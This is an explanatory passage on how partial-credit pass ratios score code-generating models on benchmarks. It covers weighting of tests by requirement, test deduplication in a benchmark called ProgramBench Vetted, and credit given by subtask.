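Partial credit on hard tasks is easier to justify for measuring models than for training them. Suppose two models solve none of 200 tasks but have average pass ratios of 0.30 and 0.45. If the ratios vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference has a standard error of 0.03, so a gap of 0.15 is too large to reasonably attribute to chance. The result shows that the second model passes more of these tests, which is enough to rank the two, but it doesn't show that the second model is halfway to a working program.

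### What the tests have in common

How much a pass ratio says about a program depends largely on how its tests divide up the task. Suppose the task has m separate requirements. If requirement i has nᵢ tests, and the program passes a share qᵢ of them, then:

pass ratio = (n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

A pass ratio weights each requirement by its number of tests, which may have little to do with its importance. For example, a command-line tool might have five commands, with 20 correct tests for each. Program A implements only the first command and has a pass ratio of 0.2. Program B implements three of the others and has a ratio of 0.6. If someone then generates 200 more correct tests for the first command, A's ratio rises to 220/300, or 0.73, and B's falls to 60/300, or 0.2, even though neither program has changed.

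Vetto tries to prevent this in *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks in the style of ProgramBench. Five models write tests for each program in up to 15 separate attempts, and a later stage removes tests that repeat behaviour already covered by others. Additional attempts are meant to cover more of the program instead of multiplying "the same credit". Vetto also wants to avoid tasks in which a model gets most of the score for copying a shallow interface, such as help messages and error texts. Removing duplicates should make partial credit more meaningful, but it doesn't show which remaining tests matter most.

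Partial credit is most informative for programs like this tool, because someone can use the three working commands even if the other two are missing. It is less informative when the requirements depend on one another. A database that accepts every command but loses its data when it restarts may pass most of its tests and still be useless for storing anything.

A typical contest problem has only one requirement, so the pass ratio depends on how many tests happen to trigger the program's mistake, as it did with ChatGPT's program for problem 58. If the tests for the grid problem had 84 small grids and 16 large ones, the slow program would pass 84% of them, but with the numbers reversed it would pass 16%.

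Dividing such a problem into subtasks makes the partial score easier to interpret. Small grids could form one subtask and large grids another, with credit for a subtask only if the program passes all its tests. The slow program would then get credit for small grids and none for large ones, however many tests there are of each. MiMo's reward also gives partial credit by subtask, according to Li and colleagues. Giving more weight to difficult tests doesn't have the same effect. If 50 large grids all make a program time out, they would all count as difficult, and the program would lose credit 50 times for one mistake.
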